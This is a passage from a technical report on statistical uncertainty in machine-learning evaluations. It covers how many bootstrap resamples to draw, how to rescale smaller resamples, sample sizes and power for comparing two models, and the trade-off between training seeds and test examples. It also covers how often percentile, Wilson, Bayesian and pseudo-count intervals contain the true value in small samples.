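Older sources recommended far fewer resamples. According to Hesterberg, Efron suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples, or even 25, are enough for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval. *Statistical Inference* likewise states that a standard error very rarely needs more than 200. These figures are based on the total error, which combines the simulation error with the often larger statistical error. For example, with 100 normally distributed observations, the estimated standard error of the mean is off by about 7% because of sampling alone. The total error is 8.7% with 200 resamples and 7.1% with 10,000. Hesterberg objects that two people with the same data should get the same answer, and that computer time is cheap. This argument is strong for stored predictions,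 since 10,000 resamples usually take seconds or minutes.

A small B does not necessarily reduce coverage, because it makes some intervals too narrow and others too wide, and these errors roughly balance over many studies. Hesterberg compares this to tossing a coin to decide between a 94% and a 96% interval.

To check whether B is large enough, a researcher can draw B values with replacement from the B resampled scores, compute the percentile again, and repeat this many times. The standard deviation of those percentiles estimates the simulation error. In one of Hesterberg's examples, an interval from 10.09 to 25.40 had simulation errors of 0.066 at the lower limit and 0.141 at the upper limit. The upper limit is noisier because the resampled values are spread more thinly there. A simpler check is to run the bootstrap again with new random draws. If a digit the researcher intends to publish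 changes, B is too small.

### Why a resample has as many rows as the data

Let r be the number of rows in each resample. (The literature calls this number m, but this report uses m for the number of ensemble members.) The average of r independent draws from the n observed scores has a standard deviation of σ̂/√r, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of those n scores. The accuracy is itself an average of n scores, so its standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the true standard deviation that σ̂ estimates. The spread of the resampled accuracies therefore matches this standard error only if r = n.

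With r = 2n, the interval would be narrower by a factor of √2. The ensemble's interval would shrink from 90.95–92.05% to 91.11–91.89% with no new test images. Csörgő and Nasari (2012) prove in *Asymptotics of Randomly Weighted u- and v-statistics* that, for averages over pairs of observations, the resampled statistic converges to the observed one if n is fixed and r grows without bound. The interval then shrinks to a single point, whatever the true value is.

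Resamples larger than the original sample are useful for planning a study. Hesterberg explains that resamples of 200 rows from 100 observations show roughly how precise a study with 200 observations would be, though they do not give a valid interval for the study with 100. A researcher with 500 labelled examples can draw resamples of 2,000 to estimate how narrow an interval for F1 or AUC would be with 2,000 examples.

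For very small samples, it can help to draw n − 1 rows instead of n in each resample. This increases the variance of the resampled mean by a factor of n/(n − 1), which exactly cancels the narrowness of the ordinary bootstrap. For the mean score of five models, each resample would contain four seeds.

### Smaller resamples and how to rescale them

The m-out-of-n bootstrap uses resamples much smaller than the data set. One reason is computing time. *Hyperparameter Selection for Subsampling Bootstraps* (2020) compares methods of this kind on simulated data sets of 100,000 observations. Since the smaller resamples vary too much, the researcher has to shrink their spread:

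standard error = √(r/n) × standard deviation of the resampled scores

With r = 1,000 rows from the ensemble's 10,000 images, the resampled accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.88 points. Multiplying by √0.1 gives 0.28 points, the same as before. Without this rescaling, the interval would be more than three times too wide.

The other reason to use smaller resamples is that the ordinary bootstrap fails for some statistics. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) gives two cases where smaller resamples work under suitable conditions: the maximum of a sample, and a parameter on the boundary of its possible values, such as a variance that may be exactly zero.

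For example, suppose a model's errors are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown limit of 10, and the largest of 10,000 test errors is 9.999. An ordinary percentile interval cannot extend above 9.999. In resamples of 100 rows, the maximum falls short of 9.999 by about 0.1 on average. For evenly spread errors, this shortfall is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the right scaling factor is r/n = 0.01 instead of √(r/n). The rescaled shortfall is about 0.001, which matches the gap between the observed maximum and 10. Adding the rescaled shortfalls to the observed maximum gives an interval that extends above it.

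The scaling factor therefore depends on the statistic, and a wrong factor gives a wrong interval. *moonboot* (Dalitz and Lögler, 2024) describes an R package that can estimate the factor from how quickly the variance falls as r increases, but advises users to supply the correct factor if they know it. Choosing r is also difficult, because the theory requires only that r grow with n while r/n approaches zero. One method tries a range of values and picks the one around which the interval's limits change least. Dalitz and Lögler draw without replacement, which works under weaker conditions, but consider the ordinary bootstrap generally preferable wherever it is valid. It is valid for accuracy, F1 and AUC on test sets of ordinary size.

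### Test examples for a single score

For an accuracy p on n independent examples, a 95% interval extends about h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on each side. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 2 points, the required number of test examples is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0004, or about 1,540. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, about 6,150. The requirement is highest at 50% accuracy, where a margin of 2 points takes 2,400 examples. Clustering multiplies the requirement by 1 + (g − 1)ρ. This factor is 3.7 in the example with ten scans per patient, so the 1,540 independent examples become about 5,700 scans.

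More resamples cannot make up for a small test set. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 resamples for every interval, but the margin on the model's accuracy before adaptation still depends heavily on the number of questions. It is about 1.3 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, 2.5 points on 1,319 simpler ones and 13.3 points on 45 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

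Accuracy on GPQA rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, which is a change from 10 to 13 correct answers out of 45. Cohen and colleagues count this among the clearest gains, but even if all 10 original correct answers stayed correct, a sign-flip test on the three changed answers would give a two-sided p-value of 0.25. The gain of 2.84 points on the 5,000 mathematics problems is smaller but much better supported, at about three standard errors even without pairing.

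### Test examples for a difference

A study that compares two models needs enough examples to detect a difference if there is one. The power of a test is the probability of a significant result when the true difference is δ. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

Let σ_D² be the variance of the per-example difference between the models' scores, so that the observed difference has a standard error of σ_D/√n. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would fall short by chance. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

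n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_D²/δ²

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose scores have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the difference is σ_D² = 0.2275 + 0.24 − 0.140 = 0.327, so n = 7.85 × 0.327/0.0025, or about 1,030 examples. Without pairing, the last term of the variance disappears and each model needs about 1,470 examples. The paper also warns against multiplying a sample size for one model's accuracy by 1 − ρ, which gives only 515, half the correct number, because the variance of the difference includes both models' variances.

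The advantage of pairing is usually larger than in this example. For 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many examples as the paired one. This implies a correlation of a little over 0.5, in line with Wang's results for language models. To test the paired formula, the study took three real pairs of models and drew many samples of the recommended size. The power was within about three percentage points of 80%.

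A researcher who doesn't know the correlation can use the agreement rate instead. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes power for accuracy in terms of the test-set size, the expected difference δ, and the share P of examples on which both models are right or both are wrong. With these definitions, σ_D² = 1 − P − δ². The table shows the number of examples needed for 80% power.

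| True difference | 80% agreement | 90% agreement | 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15,700 | 7,840 | 3,920 |
| 2 points | 3,920 | 1,950 | 970 |
| 5 points | 620 | 310 | 150 |

The two ensembles from the earlier example agree on 96.5% of the images and differ by 0.5 points. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power requires about 11,000 images, and the test set has 10,000. If the true difference were 0.5 points, a new test set of the same size would give a significant result about 76% of the time, even though the p-value in the original study was 0.008.

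A result that is only just significant needs about twice as many examples to be reliable, because its difference is 1.96 standard errors instead of the 2.80 that the formula requires, and (2.80/1.96)² is about 2.04. *Resolution Diagnostics* found such a case on HellaSwag, where two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049, the exact version gave p = 0.054, and the bootstrap interval included zero. Of the 40 leaderboard pairs, 11 differed by too little for the available number of questions. In the top ten of MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, the same was true of 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models, or 6 when the study treated the 14 subjects as clusters.

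For language models, a researcher can also collect several answers to each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of answers per question in its sample-size formula, and its example is a study designed to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power. If σ_D² is 0.20 and half of it comes from the randomness of individual answers, the study needs about 1,740 questions with one answer each. Five answers per question reduce that half from 0.10 to 0.02, so about 1,050 questions are enough. More answers can't reduce the requirement below about 870 questions, because the other half of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

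### Only 126 distinct resamples from five seeds

Seeds are usually so few that a researcher can list every possible resample. If order doesn't matter, a resample is a set of K counts that add up to K. Each set corresponds to one way of arranging K draws and K − 1 dividers in a row, so the number of distinct resamples is

(2K − 1)! / (K! (K − 1)!)

There are 10 distinct resamples for K = 3 seeds, 126 for K = 5 and 92,378 for K = 10. Drawing 1,000 different resamples requires at least seven seeds, which allow 1,716.

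The distinct resamples are not equally likely. With three seeds, the chance of drawing each seed once is 6/27, or 22%, while the chance of drawing the worst seed three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. That last probability exceeds 2.5%, so the lower limit of the 95% percentile interval is the worst seed's score. Likewise, the upper limit is the best seed's score.

*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* points out that for small samples one can compute the statistic for every distinct resample and weight each result by the probability of that resample. This removes simulation error and takes 126 calculations for five seeds.

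In *ViterbiPlanNet*, Seminara, Moltisanti and Furnari (2026) present a model that predicts the steps between the start and end of an instructional video, given footage of both. They trained it and its competitors with five seeds each. To estimate the difference between two models, they randomly draw five scores with replacement from each model's five, compute the difference between the two means, and repeat this 1,000 times. For a single model, they use 100 resamples.

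With 100 resamples, the simulation error of each limit of their 90% intervals is only about 6% of the interval's width, and with 1,000 it is only about 2%. Still, the exact calculation for a single model would have taken 126 evaluations, only 26 more than the 100 random resamples. For a difference, a computer can also go through all 126², or 15,876, combinations quickly.

The notation is also confusing because the number after "±" is the full width of the interval, not the distance from the estimate to each limit. On the CrossTask data set, the improvement in predicting four-step plans is "0.46 ± 0.61" points. If the interval is roughly symmetric, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.77, but most readers would conclude that it includes zero.

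The main limitation is that Seminara and colleagues never resample the test examples. On the small NIV data set, their model correctly predicts 32.37% of three-step plans, 2.37 points more than the best competitor, with an interval about 1.6 points wide. The published percentages imply about 270 test sequences, so the improvement amounts to six or seven sequences. If the five runs of a model largely agree on which sequences they get right, the choice of sequences alone gives each success rate a standard error of up to 2.8 points. The difference between the models then has the same standard error if their results have a correlation of 0.5. The result supports the claim that the method does better on these 270 sequences but gives little evidence that it would do better on new ones, and drawing more resamples from the five seeds would not change that.

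### Whether to buy seeds or examples

The variance decomposition for single-model results shows whether a larger budget should go to training or to test data. The researcher needs two numbers from a first round of experiments: the standard error from seeds alone, SE_seeds = s/√K, and the standard error from resampling only the examples, SE_examples. One more seed reduces the variance of the mean score by SE_seeds²/(K + 1), and x more examples reduce it by SE_examples² × x/(n + x). Setting the two equal gives the number of examples that are worth as much as one seed:

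x = n × w/(1 − w), where w = SE_seeds² / ((K + 1) × SE_examples²)

If w is 1 or more, no number of examples can replace the additional seed.

In the earlier example with five seeds and 500 test examples, the two standard errors were 0.63 and 1.84 points. This gives w = 0.0195 and x = 10, so a sixth training run would improve the estimate only as much as ten more test examples. The next table applies the formula to the four tasks that Knopov and Shvai analysed, again starting from five seeds.

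| Task | Test examples | Additional examples worth as much as a sixth seed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | about 6,300 |
| RTE | 277 | about 110 |
| SST-2 | 872 | about 11 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | about 150 |

Whether to add a seed or more test examples then depends on which costs less. Each of the MultiBERTs took days to train, so labelling another 11 sentences for SST-2 is cheaper than training another model, and even labelling 110 sentence pairs for RTE would probably cost less. For CIFAR-10, another seed is the better choice because training a small image classifier costs less than collecting and labelling 6,300 images.

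When planning a study from the beginning, the best ratio is approximately

K/n = (σ_a/σ_b) × √(cost of an example / cost of a seed)

if the interaction between seeds and examples is small. With σ_a = 0.01 and σ_b = 0.4, as in the earlier example, and prices of $0.10 per example and $100 per seed, this gives four seeds for 5,000 examples. Because of the square root, a seed that costs 100 times as much reduces the best number of seeds per example only by a factor of ten. For typical ensembles, K counts separately trained ensembles, so the price of one unit is the cost of m training runs.

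The balance shifts towards seeds when the aim is to compare two similar methods. If both find the same examples hard, the example effects cancel, and the difference between their mean scores has a variance of

2σ_a²/K + 2σ_e²/(Kn)

Both terms shrink as K grows, but only the second shrinks as n grows. With the values from the example, including σ_e² = 0.05, the standard error of the difference is 0.89 points. Doubling the number of examples reduces it to 0.77, and doubling the number of seeds reduces it to 0.63. If different examples are hard for the two methods, there is a third term that only more examples can reduce.

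These calculations are rough because s² from a few seeds is unreliable. With five seeds and normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 71% of its true value. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish SST-2 from CIFAR-10 in the table, but not to choose between six and seven seeds. Regardless of the prices, a study using a two-sided sign-flip test across seeds needs at least six pairs of runs to reach p < 0.05.

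## How often the intervals contain the true value in small samples

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that a nominal 95% interval really has 95% coverage. With few test examples or few seeds, bootstrap intervals usually have less. A single study can't reveal this, because its true value is unknown, but a simulation can:

1. Choose a true value, for example an accuracy of 0.9.
2. Draw many artificial test sets of size n from a population with that accuracy.
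3. Compute an interval from each test set.
4. Count the share of intervals that contain the true value.

When accuracy is measured on only a few examples, we can list all possible outcomes instead of using random draws. The table compares the percentile and Wilson intervals this way for a true accuracy of 0.9 and n = 10.

| Correct answers | Probability | Percentile interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
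| 10 | 34.9% | 1.0 to 1.0 (misses) | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 9 | 38.7% | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 8 | 19.4% | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 7 | 5.7% | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.40 to 0.89 (misses) |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.31 to 0.83 (misses) |
| 5 or fewer | 0.2% | misses | misses |

Adding up the probabilities of the rows where the interval contains the true value gives a coverage of 65% for the percentile interval and 93% for the Wilson interval. Nearly all of the difference comes from perfect scores, for which the percentile interval has zero width.

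### 80,000 simulated evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran such simulations for evaluations of language models. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval of ±1.96 standard errors for large samples. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (n = 3, 10, 30 and 100), 80,000 in all. Their bootstrap was the percentile interval with 10,000 resamples, so random error from resampling can't explain its results.

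Bowyer and colleagues found that, for a single model and independent questions, normal-theory and bootstrap intervals both had coverage well below the nominal level in small samples. At n = 100, nominal 95% normal-theory intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They plot the bootstrap's coverage but don't state a percentage. Both kinds of interval were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved.

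Part of the shortfall comes from data sets in which all answers are right or all are wrong. Both methods then give a zero-width interval, which misses the true value. If all true accuracies are equally likely, as in this simulation, every number of correct answers from 0 to n is equally likely too, so the share of such data sets is 2/(n + 1). This is 50% for n = 3, 18% for n = 10, 6.5% for n = 30 and 2% for n = 100. With three questions, the 95% percentile interval runs from 0 to 1 in all other cases, so its coverage is exactly 50%.

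Wilson and Bayesian intervals both came close to the nominal coverage at every sample size. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues used a prior that treats all accuracies as equally likely, and their simulation drew the true accuracies from the same distribution. This match guarantees that 95% Bayesian intervals have 95% average coverage, so the Bayesian result is less impressive than it looks. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other distributions of true accuracy, such as one concentrated around 0.83. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, but this problem faded quickly with more data.

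### Paired comparisons

Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons by giving the two models separate true accuracies and a usually positive correlation, so that both tended to succeed on the same questions. All the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference in accuracy fell well short of their nominal coverage when n was small.

The paired normal-theory interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the two models had equal true accuracy, but it became less reliable as the true difference grew. Zero-width intervals are a likely reason. If two models agree on 95% of questions, there is a 21% chance that they agree on all 30 questions in a sample. Every resampled difference is then zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which contains the true value only if the models are equally good. A method can therefore have good coverage for equal models even though some of its intervals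 give no information about how large a difference might be.

### F1 and rare classes

In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 also contained the true value less often than they should. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) studied the more difficult case in which only 10% of examples are positive. With 30 to 100 examples, the 95% percentile interval rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 its coverage was still often below 95%.

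F1 ignores true negatives and depends partly on recall, the share of positives that the model finds. If a test set of 30 examples has about three positives, recall is computed from only those three. Even a large test set can therefore be a small sample for some metrics. If 1% of 10,000 images are positive, recall is computed from only 100 images.

Anglin proposes a pseudo-count bootstrap, which adds one artificial example to each of the four groups (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives) and then resamples all n + 4 examples. In the simulations, its coverage was almost always close to 95%. For accuracy, the method adds one correct and one incorrect answer, so a perfect score no longer gives an interval of zero width.

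The Bayesian interval for F1 is almost the same as the pseudo-count bootstrap. Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts, draw many sets of shares from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over shares that add up to 1), and compute F1 for each set. A share p then has a variance of p(1 − p)/(n + 5), compared with p(1 − p)/(n + 4) in the pseudo-count bootstrap, which helps explain why both methods work well in similar conditions.

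Both also pull extreme scores towards the middle. A model that classifies all 30 examples correctly, three of them positive, has an F1 of 1.0, but adding the four artificial examples lowers it to 0.8. Such a strong adjustment is reasonable with only three positives, but the added examples then determine much of the interval.

### Clustered questions

When questions are clustered, there can be too few groups for reliable intervals even if there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated data in which each group had its own accuracy, drawn around the model's overall accuracy. In small samples, normal-theory intervals contained the true value too rarely, even when the standard error allowed for clustering. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model with the same group structure had the right coverage at every sample size.

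The simulation was a severe test because it used much higher correlations between answers in the same group than the earlier examples in this report, which used 0.1 to 0.3. It set the correlation ρ to 1/(1 + d), where d follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so half of the simulated benchmarks have a correlation above 0.59.

Anglin simulated a milder case, with an average accuracy of 0.9 and a correlation of about 0.1 between texts by the same person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, resampling whole people gave intervals that contained the true value only 91.7% of the time, even after adding an artificial person with one right and one wrong answer. Resampling people and then texts within each person raised coverage to 94.7%. The second step adds variance that resampling people already includes, which here happens to offset the intervals' narrowness. With about three texts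 per person, the second step made the intervals too wide.

A formula did equally well, although Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data. It replaces n in an interval for proportions with

n × (1.96/t)² / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

where g is the number of texts per person and t has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of people. For 20 people with 30 texts each and ρ = 0.1, the 600 texts count as 154 independent ones, and the correction for having only 20 people reduces this to 135. With this correction, the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified Wilson interval, had a coverage of 94.7%. With only the adjustment for correlation, it had 93.0%.

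### Three or five seeds

The mean score over a few seeds has two other problems. As described earlier, the bootstrap standard error of a mean is too small by a factor of √((K − 1)/K) for K seeds. The bootstrap also makes no allowance for how poorly a few scores measure their own spread. Hesterberg explains that, for symmetric data, the percentile interval acts like a t interval with 1.96 in place of the larger t multiplier. An interval of ±1.96 bootstrap standard errors therefore has a width, relative to the t interval, of

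(1.96/t) × √((K − 1)/K)

For five seeds this is 0.706 × 0.894 = 0.63, and for three seeds it is 0.456 × 0.816 = 0.37. The last column of the table shows the resulting coverage of the mean over seeds on a fixed test set, assuming that scores are normally distributed.

| Seeds | Width relative to the t interval | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
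| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |

For the five accuracies in the first section, the bootstrap version runs from 89.96 to 90.44%, and the t interval from 89.82 to 90.58%.

With three seeds, the percentile interval runs from the worst score to the best, so it misses the true mean only if all three scores are above it or all three are below it. For any symmetric continuous distribution, this happens in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of studies, so the coverage is again 75%.

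Hesterberg recommends an expanded percentile interval, which uses more extreme percentiles to match the width of the t interval. For five seeds, it uses the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. In the example, this gives an interval from 89.86 to 90.56%, which is nearly as wide as the t interval. Coverage is still poor for samples of five, because it is hard to tell from five values whether their distribution is skewed. With three seeds, the expansion changes nothing, because the interval already runs from the lowest score to the highest.

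The table applies only to variation between seeds. The narrowness of the intervals therefore matters a lot on RTE but very little on SST-2, where most of the uncertainty comes from the test examples.

### Quantiles of performance over repeated runs

A developer who will train only once may care more about a bad run than about the average one. Lehmann and Paromau (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, therefore study quantiles such as the 10% quantile, the accuracy that 90% of runs exceed. In one of their image tasks, two sets of runs had nearly equal mean accuracies of 0.874 and 0.872. The 90% intervals for this quantile were 0.870 to 0.873 for one set and 0.860 to 0.868 for the other, so the poor runs in that set were worse.

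To measure coverage, Lehmann and Paromau trained models 500 to 1,000 times in each of 42 experiments, which took about 19,000 GPU hours. They treated each large set of results as the true distribution and repeatedly drew 10, 15, 25 or 50 runs from it.

An exact interval for a quantile has two of the observed scores as its limits. The widest one runs from the worst score to the best, and it misses only if all scores fall on the same side of the true quantile. For the quantile at level u, an interval with 95% confidence therefore exists only if

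uᴷ + (1 − u)ᴷ ≤ 0.05

For the range from the smallest to the largest result to contain the true value with at least 95% probability, the median requires at least 6 runs, the 25% quantile 11, the 10% quantile 29 and the 5% quantile 59. For 90% probability, the numbers are 5, 9, 22 and 45.

An ordinary bootstrap interval can't extend beyond the observed scores either, so Lehmann and Paromau used a version that extrapolates past the worst and best runs. It gives an interval for any number of runs, but its coverage fell as low as about 85% where no exact interval existed. They conclude that 15 to 25 runs are enough for quantiles between roughly 10% and 90%, preferably with 90% confidence because 95% intervals become very wide. Ten runs give useful results for the quartiles. With so few runs, they consider the t interval for the mean a reasonable starting point.

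### How many test examples are enough

Gašparac and Štrumbelj (2018), in *Quantifying uncertainty with the bootstrap*, are more optimistic about the bootstrap than Bowyer and colleagues. They compared normal, percentile and BCa intervals on samples from normal, exponential and U-shaped distributions, with 10,000 repetitions for each sample size. All three intervals tended to be too narrow with 25 or fewer observations. BCa did best overall and the percentile interval was almost as good, but the normal interval did poorly for medians and 95th percentiles. Gašparac and Štrumbelj do not consider the low coverage a serious problem with about 50 or more observations.

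They also tested the intervals on the errors of real prediction models, treating the observed errors as the whole population. For accuracy, samples of fewer than 40 could produce resamples with no variation. Squared errors needed larger samples because a few of them were very large. BCa did worst for the difference between two models' squared errors, so its advantage for single scores may not hold for comparisons.

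The two studies disagree partly because they test different accuracies. Many of the true accuracies in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations are close to 0 or 1, where the bootstrap does worst. Fifty examples may be enough for a model with 70% accuracy, but a model with 99% accuracy gets all 50 right in 61% of test sets.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found that reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and task. They used results from 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 models for each, and drew artificial test sets from a smoothed version of each model's results. Metrics that average over classes with equal weight needed more cases than metrics that pool all classes. Among the bootstrap intervals, the basic interval usually had the worst coverage. BCa often had good coverage but failed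 badly for medians.

Hesterberg applies a stricter standard, under which a 95% interval must miss the true value between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side. For the mean of an exponential distribution, whose skewed shape Gašparac and Štrumbelj consider common for squared errors, the percentile interval needs about 2,400 observations to meet this standard. The ordinary t interval needs about 4,800, the basic interval more than 8,000, and the bootstrap t only about 100. An interval with nearly 95% total coverage can still fail by missing too often on one side, which matters when testing whether a model is better than a required minimum.

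### Alternatives for an ensemble score

The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy θ that satisfies

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

The normal interval uses the observed accuracy θ̂ under the square root, so it has zero width when θ̂ = 1. The Wilson interval uses the candidate value θ there instead, so for a perfect score it runs from n/(n + 3.84) to 1.

Bowyer and colleagues show intervals for a benchmark with 20 questions about tool use. For a model that answers all 20 correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 0.839 to 1 and the Bayesian interval from 0.839 to 0.999. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is somewhat too wide, runs from 0.832 to 1. The bootstrap interval has zero width, with both ends at 1.

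These methods all work for a fixed ensemble, because its accuracy is the proportion of answers it gets right, as with any other model, but they don't account for how accuracy varies when models are retrained. The table shows what each method assumes.

| Interval | Assumptions | Ensemble results it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson or Clopper–Pearson | Independent answers, each right or wrong | Accuracy or recall of one fixed ensemble |
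| Bayesian with an even prior | Independent examples and a suitable prior | Accuracy, recall or F1 of one fixed ensemble |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap | Independent examples, and a small pull towards the middle | Accuracy, recall or F1 of one fixed ensemble |
| t interval over examples | Independent errors whose mean is roughly normal | Mean squared error of one fixed ensemble |
| t interval over ensembles | Separately trained ensembles with roughly normal scores | Any average metric of typical ensembles on this test set |
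| Percentile or BCa bootstrap | Enough independent examples | Most metrics of one fixed ensemble, including AUC |

The t interval over ensembles needs at least two ensembles, and with two its multiplier is 12.7. For the difference between two accuracies on very few questions, Bowyer and colleagues found t intervals wider than 1, which is too wide to be useful.

None of these coverage studies tested intervals made by resampling an ensemble's members. In the earlier example with ten members, duplicate members in the resamples put the entire percentile interval above the true error, so intervals made this way would almost never contain it.

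### The case for the bootstrap

Bowyer and colleagues argue that researchers should switch to Wilson or Bayesian intervals altogether, since these do no worse on large samples and much better on small ones. Their argument is convincing for the accuracy of one model or ensemble. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and needs no resampling, and in the earlier example with 10,000 images it differs from the bootstrap interval by at most 0.02 points.

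The argument is weaker for other results because a Bayesian interval needs a model of how the data arise, and each new design needs a new model. Bowyer and colleagues use separate models for clustered questions and for paired comparisons. A study that combines several seeds, matched test examples and AUC would need another, and a poorly chosen model could do more harm than a slightly narrow interval. With the bootstrap, the researcher only has to change what to resample. Gašparac and Štrumbelj recommend it for this flexibility, and because computing time is now a small burden compared with the effort of learning classical methods properly.

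The bootstrap's flexibility does not make up for having too little data. Hesterberg observes that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, and considers this backward. The bootstrap is most useful for a complicated metric on a test set of at least several hundred examples, including enough from every class that matters. For three to five seeds, the t interval is the better choice.

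A researcher with a large test set can check coverage for a particular metric directly. For example, the researcher can treat 10,000 stored predictions as the population, draw many test sets of 200 from them, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the score on all 10,000. If only 88% do, an interval from a new test set of 200 similar examples will probably also be too narrow.
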